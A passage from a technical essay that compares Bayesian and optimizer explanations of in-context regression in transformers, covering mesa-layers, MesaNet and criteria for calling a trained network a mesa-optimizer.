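The posterior mean shrinks small outputs strongly, as ridge regression does, and subtracts a fixed amount from large ones, as the lasso does. Testing a network on both small and large outputs could therefore distinguish the three methods.

### Sparse and mixed tasks

Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on several families of tasks with non-Gaussian priors. In one family, only 3 of 20 weights were nonzero. The posterior mean was too hard to compute there, so they used a tuned lasso as the benchmark. They report that the networks matched their benchmarks in both error and implied weights, and that the sparse-task network identified the nonzero weights when given more than about ten examples. This shows that the network exploits sparsity. But because the lasso replaced the posterior mean as the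 benchmark, we can't tell from this result whether the network averages over tasks, as the posterior mean does, or minimizes a penalized error, as the lasso does.

Their experiment with a mixture of two normal distributions is more informative, because the posterior mean can be computed exactly. The first of ten weights was either 3 or −3, and the other nine came from a standard normal distribution. The posterior mean is then

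ŵ = β₊ŵ₊ + β₋ŵ₋

where ŵ₊ and ŵ₋ are the posterior means for the two kinds of task, and β₊ and β₋ are the probabilities of each kind given the prompt. The transformer's errors almost exactly followed those of this average, and so did the weights that Panwar and colleagues inferred from its predictions, at every prompt length. A program that first decided which kind of task it faced and then solved it would predict something else whenever the examples left both kinds possible. So would a program that looked for the single most probable weight vector.

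The networks' biases also followed the training data. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on sums of sine and cosine waves and measured which frequencies the networks favored when the prompt was too short to determine the function. The networks favored no frequency when all were equally common in training, low frequencies when those were more common, and high frequencies when those were more common. The Bayesian reading predicts this, but an optimizer that learned its penalty in training would behave the same way.

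Another experiment, by Panwar and colleagues, comes close to the long, non-normal list proposed at the end of the previous section. Each output was a weighted sum of 10 products of inputs, chosen from 55 possible products. The networks were trained on a fixed list of between 10 and 5,000 sets of 10 products, out of about 29 billion possible sets, and tested on sets outside the list. As the list grew, their errors approached those of least squares on all 55 products and then those of the lasso, which needs fewer examples because it exploits sparsity. A general least-squares solver would not have improved beyond the least-squares error. The networks had apparently learned the sparsity of the distribution behind the list, as a broader prior would require. The exact posterior mean again required too much computation, so the Bayesian benchmark was another transformer, trained on the full distribution.

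### A penalty that reproduces the posterior mean

An answer of 0.50 to the example (1, 1) rules out the lasso, but not a solver with some other penalty. In *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, Gribonval (2011) argued that a penalized least-squares problem can have several Bayesian interpretations, and that finding the most probable weight is only one of them. He proved that, when the task is to remove Gaussian noise from a signal, the posterior mean under any prior minimizes the squared error plus some penalty.

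For a single weight and the example (1, y), the proof takes a few lines.

1. Let m(y) be the posterior mean. With noise variance 1, its slope equals the posterior variance, which is positive, so m(y) always rises with y.
2. Each possible answer z therefore belongs to exactly one output, y(z).
3. Choose a penalty whose slope at z is y(z) − z. The sum ½(y − z)² + penalty then has slope y(z) − y.
4. This slope is negative when z is below m(y) and positive when z is above it, so the minimum is at m(y).

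For the Laplace prior, the penalty is rounded near zero, like a ridge penalty with λ ≈ 1.1, and nearly straight far from zero, like the lasso penalty. The argument works for any rising function, so we can infer little from the existence of the penalty about how a network computes its answer.

*Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?* (Gribonval and Machart, 2013) extended the result to linear regression. The theorem requires an input matrix of full rank and Gaussian noise on every output. The mixture experiment above had no noise, so the theorem does not cover it as stated. *On Bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) proved a similar result for a variant of Poisson noise.

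Not every penalized least-squares estimate is a posterior mean. When the input matrix is invertible, an estimate can be a posterior mean only if its penalty is smooth, and the lasso penalty has a corner at zero. In that case, no prior makes the lasso estimate a posterior mean, not even the Laplace prior from which people usually derive it. Gribonval and Machart also cite a proof that, for tasks drawn from a Laplace prior and random normal inputs, least squares beats the lasso unless the number of examples is at least roughly 15% of the number of weights.

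The penalty in the theorem may depend on the noise and on the inputs in the prompt, so a better test is possible. Suppose that w is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the noise variance is 1. After the example (1, 1), the posterior mean is 0.76. Adding the example (2, 0) leaves it at 0.76, because the two tasks predict 2 and −2, which are equally far from the output 0. A solver that kept the penalty that gave 0.76 for the first prompt would treat (2, 0) as evidence that w is close to zero, and its answer would drop to 0.20.

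Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, proves that if a prior confines the weights to a bounded region and allows more than one value, no single penalty, however irregular, gives the posterior mean at two different noise variances. The theorem applies to prompts because, for one weight, several examples are equivalent to a single measurement of w with noise variance σ²/Σᵢxᵢ², so different inputs act like different noise levels. The theorem does not cover the Laplace prior, which is unbounded, but that prior has the same problem. Near zero, its penalty must resemble a ridge penalty with λ ≈ 1.1 when the only input is 1, and with λ ≈ 2.1 when the inputs are 1 and 2. In the earlier examples, only the Gaussian prior avoided the problem, because one ridge penalty works for every prompt.

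The discrepancy can be hard to see in average errors. For weights of ±1, Liu took the penalty that is exact at noise variance 2 and applied it at variance 3. This increased the mean squared error by only 0.0026. Researchers would do better to choose prompts for which the two programs give clearly different outputs, such as the pair above.

If a network passed this test, that would rule out the most natural inner objective, squared error plus a fixed penalty, but not every objective. The network could still rebuild its penalty for each prompt, but the penalty in the proof comes from inverting the posterior mean, so the network would need the Bayesian answers before it could set up its objective. It could also minimize a different kind of objective, since the posterior minimizes Zellner's criterion for every prior and every prompt.

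### Layers that choose what to measure

A non-Gaussian prior can also change what a network gains from having several layers. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) analyzes this by limiting how many numbers the network can take from the examples. Each number is the output yᵢ times a chosen combination of the entries of xᵢ, averaged over all examples. With many examples and standard normal inputs, this average is a noisy measurement of w in one direction. A network limited to M measurements can make them all in one layer or make one in each of M layers.

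Under a Gaussian prior, spreading the measurements over several layers gains nothing. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 2, the posterior variance was 1/(1 + 4 + 1) = 1/6, which doesn't depend on the outputs. Likewise, the result of a measurement never changes how much uncertainty remains in each direction, so it can't change which direction is best to measure next. The best plan is to measure the M directions in which the prior varies most, and one layer can do that. This conclusion depends on the inputs having the same distribution in every prompt. Raj and Reddy cite work by Bordelon and co-authors in which the spread of the inputs varies between prompts, and extra layers help by taking more gradient steps.

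Raj and Reddy constructed a prior from a binary tree to make depth useful. The two-level version has three weights, a, b and c. If a is positive, b is nonzero and c is zero. If a is negative, b is zero and c is nonzero. The nonzero weight of b and c can have either sign, which makes four tasks. A two-layer network can first measure a, then whichever of b and c is nonzero.

A one-layer network has to choose both measurements in advance. It can measure a and the sum b + c, which also identifies the task, but the sum includes noise from the weight that is zero. This noise grows with each level because the number of irrelevant weights doubles. The tree in the experiments had 8 levels, 255 weights and 256 tasks. Raj and Reddy calculate that, at the chosen noise level, measurements of such sums can resolve about 2.8 levels, and measurements that follow the path about 5.6.

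In this network, a feedforward block, which processes each position separately, uses the results of earlier measurements to set the keys of the next attention layer. These keys determine the direction of the next measurement. In theory, the best direction is the one with the lowest expected final error, given the results so far and assuming that later directions are also chosen well. Training can store the solution as a rule that maps earlier results to the next direction, so the network does not have to solve this optimization problem for each prompt.

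Raj and Reddy trained three kinds of network with equal measurement budgets. Under a Gaussian prior, all three did about equally well. Under the tree prior, a single layer with feedforward blocks matched the best plan they found for choosing all measurements in advance. The deep network did better than that plan but worse than the simple strategy of following the signs down the tree. Neither longer prompts nor larger feedforward blocks closed the gap. Depth also helped more conventional transformers with linear and softmax attention.

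Raj and Reddy could search only some of the possible fixed plans, so the deep network's better predictions do not show that it adapts its measurements. They therefore tested this by intervening on the keys. They recorded the network's keys on a donor prompt from one task, then ran it on a prompt from another task, substituting the donor's keys from a chosen layer onward. The error rose sharply when the two tasks' paths separated near the top of the tree and the substitution began in an early layer. It hardly changed when the tasks were close together or the substitution began in a late layer. As a control, they substituted keys from another prompt of the same task. The same experiment on a standard linear-attention transformer gave a similar pattern.

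This is good causal evidence that what later layers measure depends on what earlier layers found. Raj and Reddy call the process an adaptive search over hypotheses, which fits because each clear measurement halves the number of tasks that remain possible. The search is also a way of doing posterior inference, so both readings can hold here. The expected final error would be the score for this search, and it explains which rule training should produce, but nothing in the experiments indicates that the network calculates this error or compares directions by it. Whether following a stored rule counts as search depends on the disputed definitions discussed with Hagiwara's circuit.

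The tree also weakens a sign of optimization that earlier sections relied on, a guess that uses all the examples and improves from layer to layer. If noise is ignored, the expected squared error of the posterior mean falls from 1 to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.12 over the first three layers. Each layer averages over every example, so the network shows this sign without taking any gradient steps. Unlike gradient descent, which keeps correcting the same weights, the network measures new weights at each layer.

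### Predictive distributions by gradient descent

Some networks, like those that Müller and colleagues trained, output a distribution for y instead of a single number. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) shows how gradient descent can compute the uncertainty as well as the prediction. An output distribution therefore doesn't rule out the optimization reading, though it seems to fit the Bayesian one much better because minimizing a squared error gives a single answer with no uncertainty.

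Their setting is Gaussian process regression, which extends regression with a Gaussian prior from straight lines to curves. The linear case is enough to explain the idea. The predictive distribution is normal there, so its mean and variance determine it completely. The mean is the ridge prediction. For prior variance 1, the variance is

x·x + σ² − (ridge prediction at x when each output yᵢ is replaced by xᵢ·x)

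so a second ridge regression supplies the variance. It has the same inputs but artificial outputs, which record how similar each example's input is to the new one.

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) and the new input x = 3, the artificial examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6). Ridge regression on the artificial examples with λ = 1 gives a weight of 15/6 = 2.5 and a prediction of 7.5, so the predictive variance is 9 + 1 − 7.5 = 2.5. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can solve this regression and the one on the original examples in parallel.

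| Steps | Predictive mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 3.74 | 2.98 |
| Limit | 4.00 | 2.50 |

In the construction, each attention layer after the setup layer takes one step on each of the two problems. A small feedforward network then converts the mean and variance into probabilities for bins that cover the possible outputs. Kang and colleagues prove that the error from the attention layers shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, while the binning error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of bins. If such a network is an optimizer, it has two objectives, and the second does not include the outputs in the prompt.

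The results above are for weights that Kang and colleagues chose by hand, but they also trained networks. In one version, the weights kept the pattern of the construction. In another, every weight that is nonzero in the construction could vary freely. Even these freer networks kept the construction's layout, so training had little opportunity to find an entirely different method. Their distributions came closer to the exact ones with more layers and more bins. The improvement with depth roughly followed a power law, which is slower than the exponential rate in the proof.

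Kang and colleagues' most useful evidence about the mechanism is how their networks failed on prompt lengths outside the training range. Gradient descent diverges if its steps are too long, and the longest safe step shrinks as examples are added. On the running data it is 2/6 ≈ 0.33, but with ten copies of each example it is 2/51 ≈ 0.04, so steps of 0.1 would no longer work. Kang and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on prompts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on 40 to 200. Without normalized attention, the errors rose sharply outside the training range. With attention weights that sum to one, which keeps the longest safe step roughly constant, the errors stayed stable. An iterative solver should behave like this, but an exact formula should not, because it has no step length. Kang and colleagues caution that ordinary training need not produce their mechanism.

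### Does calibrated uncertainty favor the Bayesian reading?

A network is calibrated if, for example, its 90% intervals contain the true output 90% of the time. Calibration is weak evidence for either the Bayesian or the optimization description, because training a network to assign high probability to the true output rewards calibration whatever mechanism produces it. The construction above, for instance, achieves calibration by gradient descent.

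A network can be calibrated while ignoring its prompt. In the running example, the output at x = 3 has variance 10 before any examples, so a network that always gives the interval from −5.2 to 5.2 covers the output in 90% of tasks. After the two examples, the correct interval runs from 1.4 to 6.6, half as wide. An evaluation therefore has to consider width as well as coverage, and Kang and colleagues report both. They also compared a trained transformer with a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento. The two agreed closely except in areas with no nearby sales, where a reliable measure of uncertainty would matter most.

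Non-Gaussian priors allow a more demanding test, because the correct uncertainty then depends on the outputs. If w is +1 or −1, the example (1, 0) leaves both values equally likely, and the posterior variance is 1. The example (1, 3) has the same input, but it makes +1 almost certain and reduces the variance to 0.01. A network that computed its uncertainty from the inputs alone, as the construction does, would give the same variance in both cases.

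The shape of the distribution matters as well. After the example (1, 0), the output at x = 3 should be close to 3 or to −3. A normal distribution with the correct mean and variance would peak at 0, where its density is almost 30 times too large. Kang and colleagues suggest that several attention heads could handle such mixtures by running one solver for each component, but they leave the full treatment to future work. A trained network that put its probability around 3 and −3 would have to compute more than a mean and a variance, but researchers would still have to examine its internals to find out whether it runs a separate solver for each possibility.

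## Sequence models with a least-squares solver inside a layer

It is hard to tell whether a trained network contains a solver, so a network with a built-in solver is a useful comparison. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, designed the mesa-layer for this purpose. It replaces an attention layer and solves a ridge regression at every position in the sequence. They also trained ordinary attention layers on the same sequences and looked for signs that these had learned to do something similar.

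### The built-in objective

Like an attention layer, the mesa-layer uses learned matrices K, V and Q to turn the state at each position i into a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a query qᵢ. The keys serve as the inputs of a regression and the values as its outputs. At position t, the layer finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σᵢ |vᵢ − Φkᵢ|² + ½λ|Φ|²

where the sum covers all positions up to t. It then applies this matrix to the query, which gives

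(Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹qₜ

and adds the result to the state after one more learned multiplication. With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 3, query 3 and λ = 1, the formula gives 8 · (1/6) · 3 = 4.0, the ridge prediction from the running example. Linear attention leaves out the inverse, so it gives 8 · 3 = 24, or 2.4 with a step size of 0.1.

The designers fixed the linear model, the squared error, the form of the penalty and the exact minimization. Training sets λ and the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries, so it determines what the regression predicts and from what. Training can even make λ so large that the solver returns almost the same answer as one gradient step. With λ = 100, the solution on the running data is 8/105 ≈ 0.076, while one gradient step of size 0.01 gives 0.08.

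Like one of the constructions by Akyürek and colleagues, the 2023 version of the layer updates the inverse one example at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula. It therefore reaches the minimum without successive approximations.

### Ordinary attention on the same sequences

The training sequences came from linear dynamical systems, in which each observation is a fixed matrix times the previous one, plus noise:

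sₜ₊₁ = Wsₜ + ε

Von Oswald and colleagues drew a new orthogonal matrix W for every sequence. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The network had to predict the next observation at each step. This is still in-context regression, but each observation is both the output of one example and the input of the next.

A single layer of linear attention, given each observation together with the previous one, learned to take one gradient step. Its loss converged to that of gradient descent with the best step size and starting point, and its weight matrices had the same pattern as the hand-built construction. A single mesa-layer did much better, as expected of a layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly.

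For deeper networks, they proposed a scheme that splits the ridge prediction into two factors. Most layers approximate (Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹qₜ, called the preconditioned input, and a last layer multiplies it by Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. In the running example, the preconditioned input is 3/6 = 0.5. Starting from z = 0 and repeatedly adding 0.1 · (3 − 6z) to z gives 0.30, 0.42 and 0.47. Multiplying these by 8 gives predictions of 2.40, 3.36 and 3.74, the same as those of gradient descent on J/2. But like Newton's algorithm for the inverse, the scheme uses the outputs 2 and 3 only in the final multiplication.

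The loss of a trained six-layer network almost perfectly matched that of six steps of this scheme. The match is more convincing because von Oswald and colleagues tuned the scheme to predict well, not to imitate the network. However, different methods can have the same average loss. The trained weights were also very regular, and averaging them with a version that used 16 numbers per attention head instead of 3,200 hardly changed the loss. The network therefore seems to run a compact algorithm, but the researchers could not match the compressed formula exactly to their scheme.

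Standard transformers with softmax attention gave similar results. Their first layer learned to copy the previous observation into the current position, which creates the pairs that a regression needs. When the observations had many dimensions, a linear layer trained to imitate any later softmax layer could replace it with little loss in performance. The losses of networks with three and seven layers closely matched those of three and seven steps of the scheme, respectively.

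Von Oswald and colleagues describe the learned algorithm as inference under the correct prior, but this is not quite right, because the ridge penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior and their matrices were orthogonal. In one dimension, an orthogonal matrix is +1 or −1, and the previous section showed that no single penalty works for that prior. Without noise, ridge regression with a vanishing penalty does give the posterior mean here, and von Oswald (2023) described the noise as small in a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*. Noisier sequences could show whether the networks had learned that W is orthogonal or were only doing ridge regression.

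### What the probes leave open

Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer's state in the deeper networks to recover the preconditioned input and the next observation, which is the prediction target. Both probes became more accurate with depth and sequence length.

A network that followed the scheme exactly would use the example outputs only at the end, so the target should become readable by the target probe only in the last layer. Instead, it became gradually easier to read across the layers, which the losses could not show. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that the network runs a hybrid that improves its prediction and its preconditioned input at the same time.

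This is reasonable, but training optimizes the last layer to produce the target, so any network that builds up its answer over several layers could show the same trend. The probe for the preconditioned input is more specific, since that quantity has no obvious use except in solving a regression. But Newton's algorithm and the closed-form solution can produce it too.

The probes also do not show that later layers use the information they detect, which may have no effect on the output. A causal test would change the quantity and check the prediction, but the probing experiments only read the state. In the running example, changing only the preconditioned input from 0.5 to 0.25 should lower the prediction from 4.0 to 2.0. In his talk, von Oswald said that researchers "fall back to linear probes" for deeper networks, and called the result on his slide "cherry picked". The paper reports averages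 over five training runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not address causation.

The networks' mistakes on a new kind of prompt are better evidence about the mechanism. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained transformers ordinary regression prompts (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …). The error rose briefly at the start, then fell as examples were added, but stayed higher than necessary. They attribute this to the network still pairing every observation with the next one, including meaningless pairs such as (y₁, x₂). In the running example, the sequence 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 would produce the pairs (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 3). Ridge regression on all four gives a slope of 21/19 ≈ 1.11 and a prediction of 3.3 instead of 4.0. Least squares on the overlapping pairs produced a similar error curve, including the early rise. Adding a trained separator between examples improved the networks'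 predictions considerably.

### When one layer provably learns a gradient step

The experiments show what training found in particular runs, while Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved when training must produce a layer that performs a gradient step. They studied one layer of linear attention, trained by gradient flow on noiseless sequences xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, where W is diagonal and its diagonal entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1. The layer's weights start in a diagonal pattern.

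The condition on the first observation, x₁, is roughly that any product of its entries averages to zero if one of them appears only once, and that certain higher moments are finite and the same for every entry. Independent entries with the same distribution, mean zero and finite moments satisfy it. When the condition holds, training converges to a model that takes one gradient step from W = 0 on the least-squares loss.

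The gradient step can still predict badly. W doesn't change the size of an entry, so an entry that starts at size a stays at size a. On a long prompt, one gradient step then predicts ca² times the correct value, where training fixes c. The squared error is proportional to a²(1 − ca²)², and its average is lowest at c = E[a⁴]/E[a⁶]. For a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², this is 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶) = 1/(5σ²). The prediction is then 20% of the correct value for an entry of size σ, 80% for one of size 2σ, and 180% for one of size 3σ. The average is 20%, as Zheng and colleagues proved, and longer prompts don't help.

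To recover the true process, the layer needs a stronger condition, under which this one step size is right for every possible first observation. Zheng and colleagues show that this condition holds if x₁ has a single nonzero entry, equal to c₀ or −c₀ for a fixed c₀. Common distributions such as the normal distribution do not satisfy it.

The optimizer description clearly fits this layer better than the Bayesian one, because the layer provably takes a gradient step but is a poor Bayesian predictor. When x₁ has no zero entries, a Bayesian predictor could recover W exactly by dividing x₂ by x₁ entry by entry, but linear attention cannot divide.

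If x₁ doesn't meet the first condition, the layer may not learn plain gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues proved this for an x₁ whose entries all equal 1. In their simulations, the layer learned something like a preconditioned step. They could restore the plain gradient step by keeping the off-diagonal weights fixed during training. They leave the general case open, and their first condition is sufficient but not shown to be necessary.

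*In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that even on noisy systems, the error of a broad class of one-layer linear transformers stays above a positive minimum, however long the sequence. A layer that takes one gradient step has this limit because the right step size depends on the variance of the observations. In one dimension with noise variance 1, the long-run variance is 1/(1 − w²), which is 1.3 for w = 0.5 and 5.3 for w = 0.9, so no fixed step size suits both. The paper also constructs a transformer that approaches least squares with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length, but it does not show that training finds this transformer. The mesa-layer avoids the step-size problem in one layer because it divides by the spread of its own keys.

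### MesaNet

The original mesa-layer was slow to train because it had to process positions one after another. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) redesigned it for language models with up to a billion parameters. The redesign adds learned gates, which let the layer give some examples less weight and gradually forget old ones, and replaces the exact update of the inverse with conjugate gradient, an iterative method.

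Conjugate gradient solves the equation (H + Λ)z = q, where H is the weighted sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ and Λ holds the penalties. It starts with a guess for z. At each step, it computes the remaining error q − (H + Λ)z and moves z in a direction chosen so that later steps don't undo earlier ones. The layer then multiplies z by the weighted sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ, as in the scheme for deep attention networks. With no steps, z is q, and the layer reduces to gated linear attention.

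During training, the solver ran 30 steps per problem. At test time, it can stop once the remaining error falls below a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the model performed as well as with 30 steps but used only about 9 on average. The number needed depends on the data and the attention head. In each layer, one or two heads had problems that became harder to solve as the sequence grew, while the other heads' problems stayed easy. Cutting steps equally for all heads mainly hurt predictions late in the sequence.

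The gains were modest. On six text collections, a billion-parameter MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79, about the same as a transformer's, compared with 14.03 for gated linear attention and 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet, which takes one gradient step for each new example. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual next word a higher probability. The table gives accuracies in percent on three groups of tests.

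| Network | Reasoning over longer text | Recall from the prompt | Unscrambling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 44.3 | 39.6 | 7.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet's large deficit in recall fits its design, because it compresses the whole sequence into matrices of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps every position. With k solver steps, the layer needs roughly k times as many operations as gated linear attention, and von Oswald and colleagues call this its biggest shortcoming.

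### An optimizer with learned inputs

Under the 2019 definition of an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues, the original mesa-layer is as hard to classify as Hagiwara's circuit, since both compute an exact minimum by formula. The layer in MesaNet fits the definition much better because it moves through candidates for z, measures how far each is from a solution, and can use this measurement to decide when to stop.

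However, conjugate gradient minimizes ½zᵀ(H + Λ)z − qᵀz rather than the squared error that the designers wrote down. In the running example, this objective is 3z² − 3z, which has its minimum at z = 0.5. The example outputs do not appear in it. Like Hagiwara's circuit, the layer also holds the sums that determine the squared error, so it is fair to say that it represents both objectives, but its search uses only the first.

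Even if the layer is an optimizer, it is not a mesa-optimizer in the usual sense, despite its name, because the designers supplied the solver. The 2023 paper reserves the term for mechanisms that a network acquires through training. The MesaNet paper is more specific and says that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. It is also debatable whether the whole network is an optimizer, since a program that calls a least-squares routine need not be one. A MesaNet solves a separate regression in every head of every layer, and its final output does not minimize the loss of any of them.

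The learned inputs can give a head an objective that its designers did not choose. The values don't have to represent the next word, or the keys the current one. If the gates removed the first example from the running data, the layer would fit only (2, 3) and its answer would change from 1.33 to 6/5 = 1.20. Gates in later layers can also depend on earlier results, so they might give less weight to examples that an earlier layer predicted badly. Each head would still minimize a squared error, but the stack could behave as if it used a different loss. The transformers that kept using the pair (y₁, x₂) show how a learned choice of examples can become wrong on a new kind of prompt.

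A layer's built-in loss may also be a poor guide to how the network uses the layer. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) studied other layers with a built-in loss, this one for matching keys to values. These layers take gradient steps on the loss while they process a sequence. The researchers reversed the steps, so that the layers increased the loss, and retrained the networks from scratch. A language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and image models did about as well as before. The rest of the network can compensate by learning values with the opposite sign. It would be odd to call the original loss the layer's objective if the network works equally well when the layer increases it.

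Liu and colleagues also found that taking more steps at test time lowered the built-in loss but made the predictions worse. In MesaNet, more accurate solutions came with better predictions. Both kinds of network did worse when the number of steps differed from the number used in training, so this contrast is less informative than it looks. The comparison with gated linear attention is fairer, because those networks were trained without solver steps. They did slightly worse than MesaNet. Solving the regression therefore seems to help, but the small difference in perplexity suggests that most of the model's ability comes from elsewhere.

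## Comparing the cases: which criteria call the network an optimizer

We know that MesaNet contains a solver because its designers built one in. With the other networks we have to rely on tests, and the earlier cases used several of them one at a time. Here are six, each phrased as a question with a yes or no answer:

1. Minimization: does the network's output minimize some objective?
2. Steps: does the network form a candidate answer and improve it in steps?
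3. Separate objective: does the network represent its objective apart from the procedure that uses it?
4. Retargeting: can someone change only what specifies the objective, and so make the same procedure pursue a different one?
5. Extra computation: does more computation on the same prompt bring the answer closer to the optimum?
6. New tasks: does the answer stay good on tasks outside the training prior?

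| Case | Minimization | Steps | Separate objective | Retargeting | Extra computation | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, Gaussian prior | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed |
| Linear attention, gradient steps | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closed-form circuit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed list of tasks | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Short list no, long list yes |
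| Non-Gaussian prior | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Built-in solver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some cases cover several networks, so I chose which ones to describe. The ridge row covers ordinary trained transformers. The gradient row covers the linear construction and the trained networks that match it, and the closed-form row covers the circuit that Hagiwara built by hand, which only some of the trained networks seem to use. For non-Gaussian priors, I chose the deep network that Raj and Reddy trained on the tree of tasks, because they intervened on its workings. The last row covers only MesaNet's solver layer, not the language model around it. "Unknown" means that the experiments described so far don't answer the question.

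The solver layer is the only case that meets every criterion, but it is not a mesa-optimizer in the usual sense (see the previous section).

### Every network minimizes something

Even a brick has a behavioral objective by Hubinger and colleagues' account. So does a network that does regression, because whatever number M it outputs minimizes (a − M)² over all possible answers a.

The test still excludes almost nothing if we allow only objectives that someone might write down without seeing the output first. Every posterior mean minimizes an expected squared error, whatever the prior, and even a network that outputs zero for every prompt minimizes the squared error plus a very large penalty on the weights. Every entry in the first column of the table must therefore be "yes".

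### Gradient steps and the circuit get opposite verdicts

The claim that the gradient-step networks are mesa-optimizers goes back to von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They call trained transformers mesa-optimizers on the grounds that these networks fit a model by gradient descent while processing the prompt, which makes the steps test their whole definition of a mesa-optimizer.

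For a single linear layer, their evidence includes the weights as well as matching predictions. After they corrected for differences in scale that don't affect the output, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones. A mixture of the two sets of weights also had the same loss as either set. Mixing the weights of two unrelated programs would normally give a much higher loss, so this is a good reason to think that the layer computes the gradient step the way the construction does.

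But Hubinger and colleagues, who coined the term, also require an explicit objective, and von Oswald and colleagues themselves call the inner loss "implicit" in stating their hypothesis. The linear network fails the separate-objective test because, as noted earlier, its layers contain only the formula for a step. This means it cannot be retargeted either, since reversing the sign of the step size gives it no new optimum to reach. The network is an optimizer by the steps test but not by the retargeting test, so people can disagree about whether it is an optimizer while agreeing on every experimental result.

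The circuit and the gradient network each pass four of the six tests. The circuit fails two that the gradient network passes. It computes its answer without improving a candidate, and more computation after it has divided C by V would not improve the answer. But it passes two that the gradient network fails, because it holds C and V, which specify the loss, and changing V makes the same division minimize something else. Both pass the minimization test, which everything passes, and the new-tasks test, which I will argue has little to do with optimization.

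The circuit passes the retargeting test only because the test is lenient, though. Adding a constant to V penalizes the slope, but an extra example with a suitable input and output would have the same effect. Adding the example (1, 0) to the prompt changes the gradient network's objective from L to J in this way. If the test required an objective that no set of examples could imitate under squared error, such as absolute error, the circuit would fail too. The solver layer would also fail, because its adjustable penalties are equivalent to extra examples, and the table would then have no yes in its retargeting column.

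### The ordinary transformer takes steps too

The ridge row has a yes for steps, even though the Bayesian description fits this case best. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) found that later layers of trained transformers correspond to more and more iterations of Newton's method for inverting a matrix. The predictions improve from layer to layer until they reach the least-squares solution with the shortest weight vector, which is also the ridge regression solution in the limit of zero noise.

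This yes is lenient, because the steps of Newton's method, as explained earlier, need not be reducing the error on the examples.

*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) takes the opposite view. The two positions are compatible if the networks' predictions match least squares on familiar prompts but not on unfamiliar ones. A network that ran least squares would handle any task, so I have marked the new-tasks entry as disputed.

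### Closer to which optimum?

The extra-computation test requires running the network for longer than usual. Comparing an early layer with a late one only repeats the steps test, which is why I marked the ridge row unknown. Von Oswald and colleagues could run their network for longer by applying a trained linear layer repeatedly, but an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of different layers.

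Adding examples also differs from adding computation, because it gives the network more information. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a transformer on a mixture of two families of tasks and found that its error fell steadily as the prompt grew. The transformer stayed close to the Bayesian predictor for the mixture and, with enough examples, approached a predictor given the true family in advance. In a harder version with three families, the Bayesian predictor needed more examples to identify the family when there was more noise. A network that looked up its answers in a table could also improve with more examples.

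The test also has to specify which optimum is meant, because more computation can bring the network closer to the minimum of its inner objective but further from the best prediction. In the running example, two gradient steps of size 0.118 on the plain squared error happen to end at the posterior mean, 1.33. A third step of the same size moves the guess to 1.49, and further steps take it to 1.60. The squared error on the prompt keeps falling, but the expected squared error under the posterior rises from 0.17 to 0.19 and then to 0.24.

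If extra steps made a network's predictions worse while improving its fit to the prompt, this would be evidence for an inner objective that differs from the base objective. An estimator whose extra steps refine an approximation to the posterior mean would not show this pattern. The test requires a small enough step size, because gradient descent with steps that are too long worsens both the predictions and the fit to the prompt.

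### New tasks measure breadth

A program could go through the two-entry list from the earlier section, compute the squared error of w = 0.5 and of w = 2 on the prompt, and return the value with the smaller error. This is search even by Vendrov's narrow definition, because the program enumerates candidates and evaluates each one. Yet it fails the new-tasks test, because on ten copies of (1, 1) it returns 0.5, although w = 1 fits perfectly. The closed-form solution returns 1 and passes the test without evaluating any candidates.

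The test measures how many tasks a method covers. A search covers only its search space, and a formula covers every case for which its derivation holds. The column therefore divides the networks by this breadth. The division is clearest in the row for fixed lists, where the answer for the same architecture changes from no to yes as the list gets longer, although nobody knows whether the algorithm also changes in kind.

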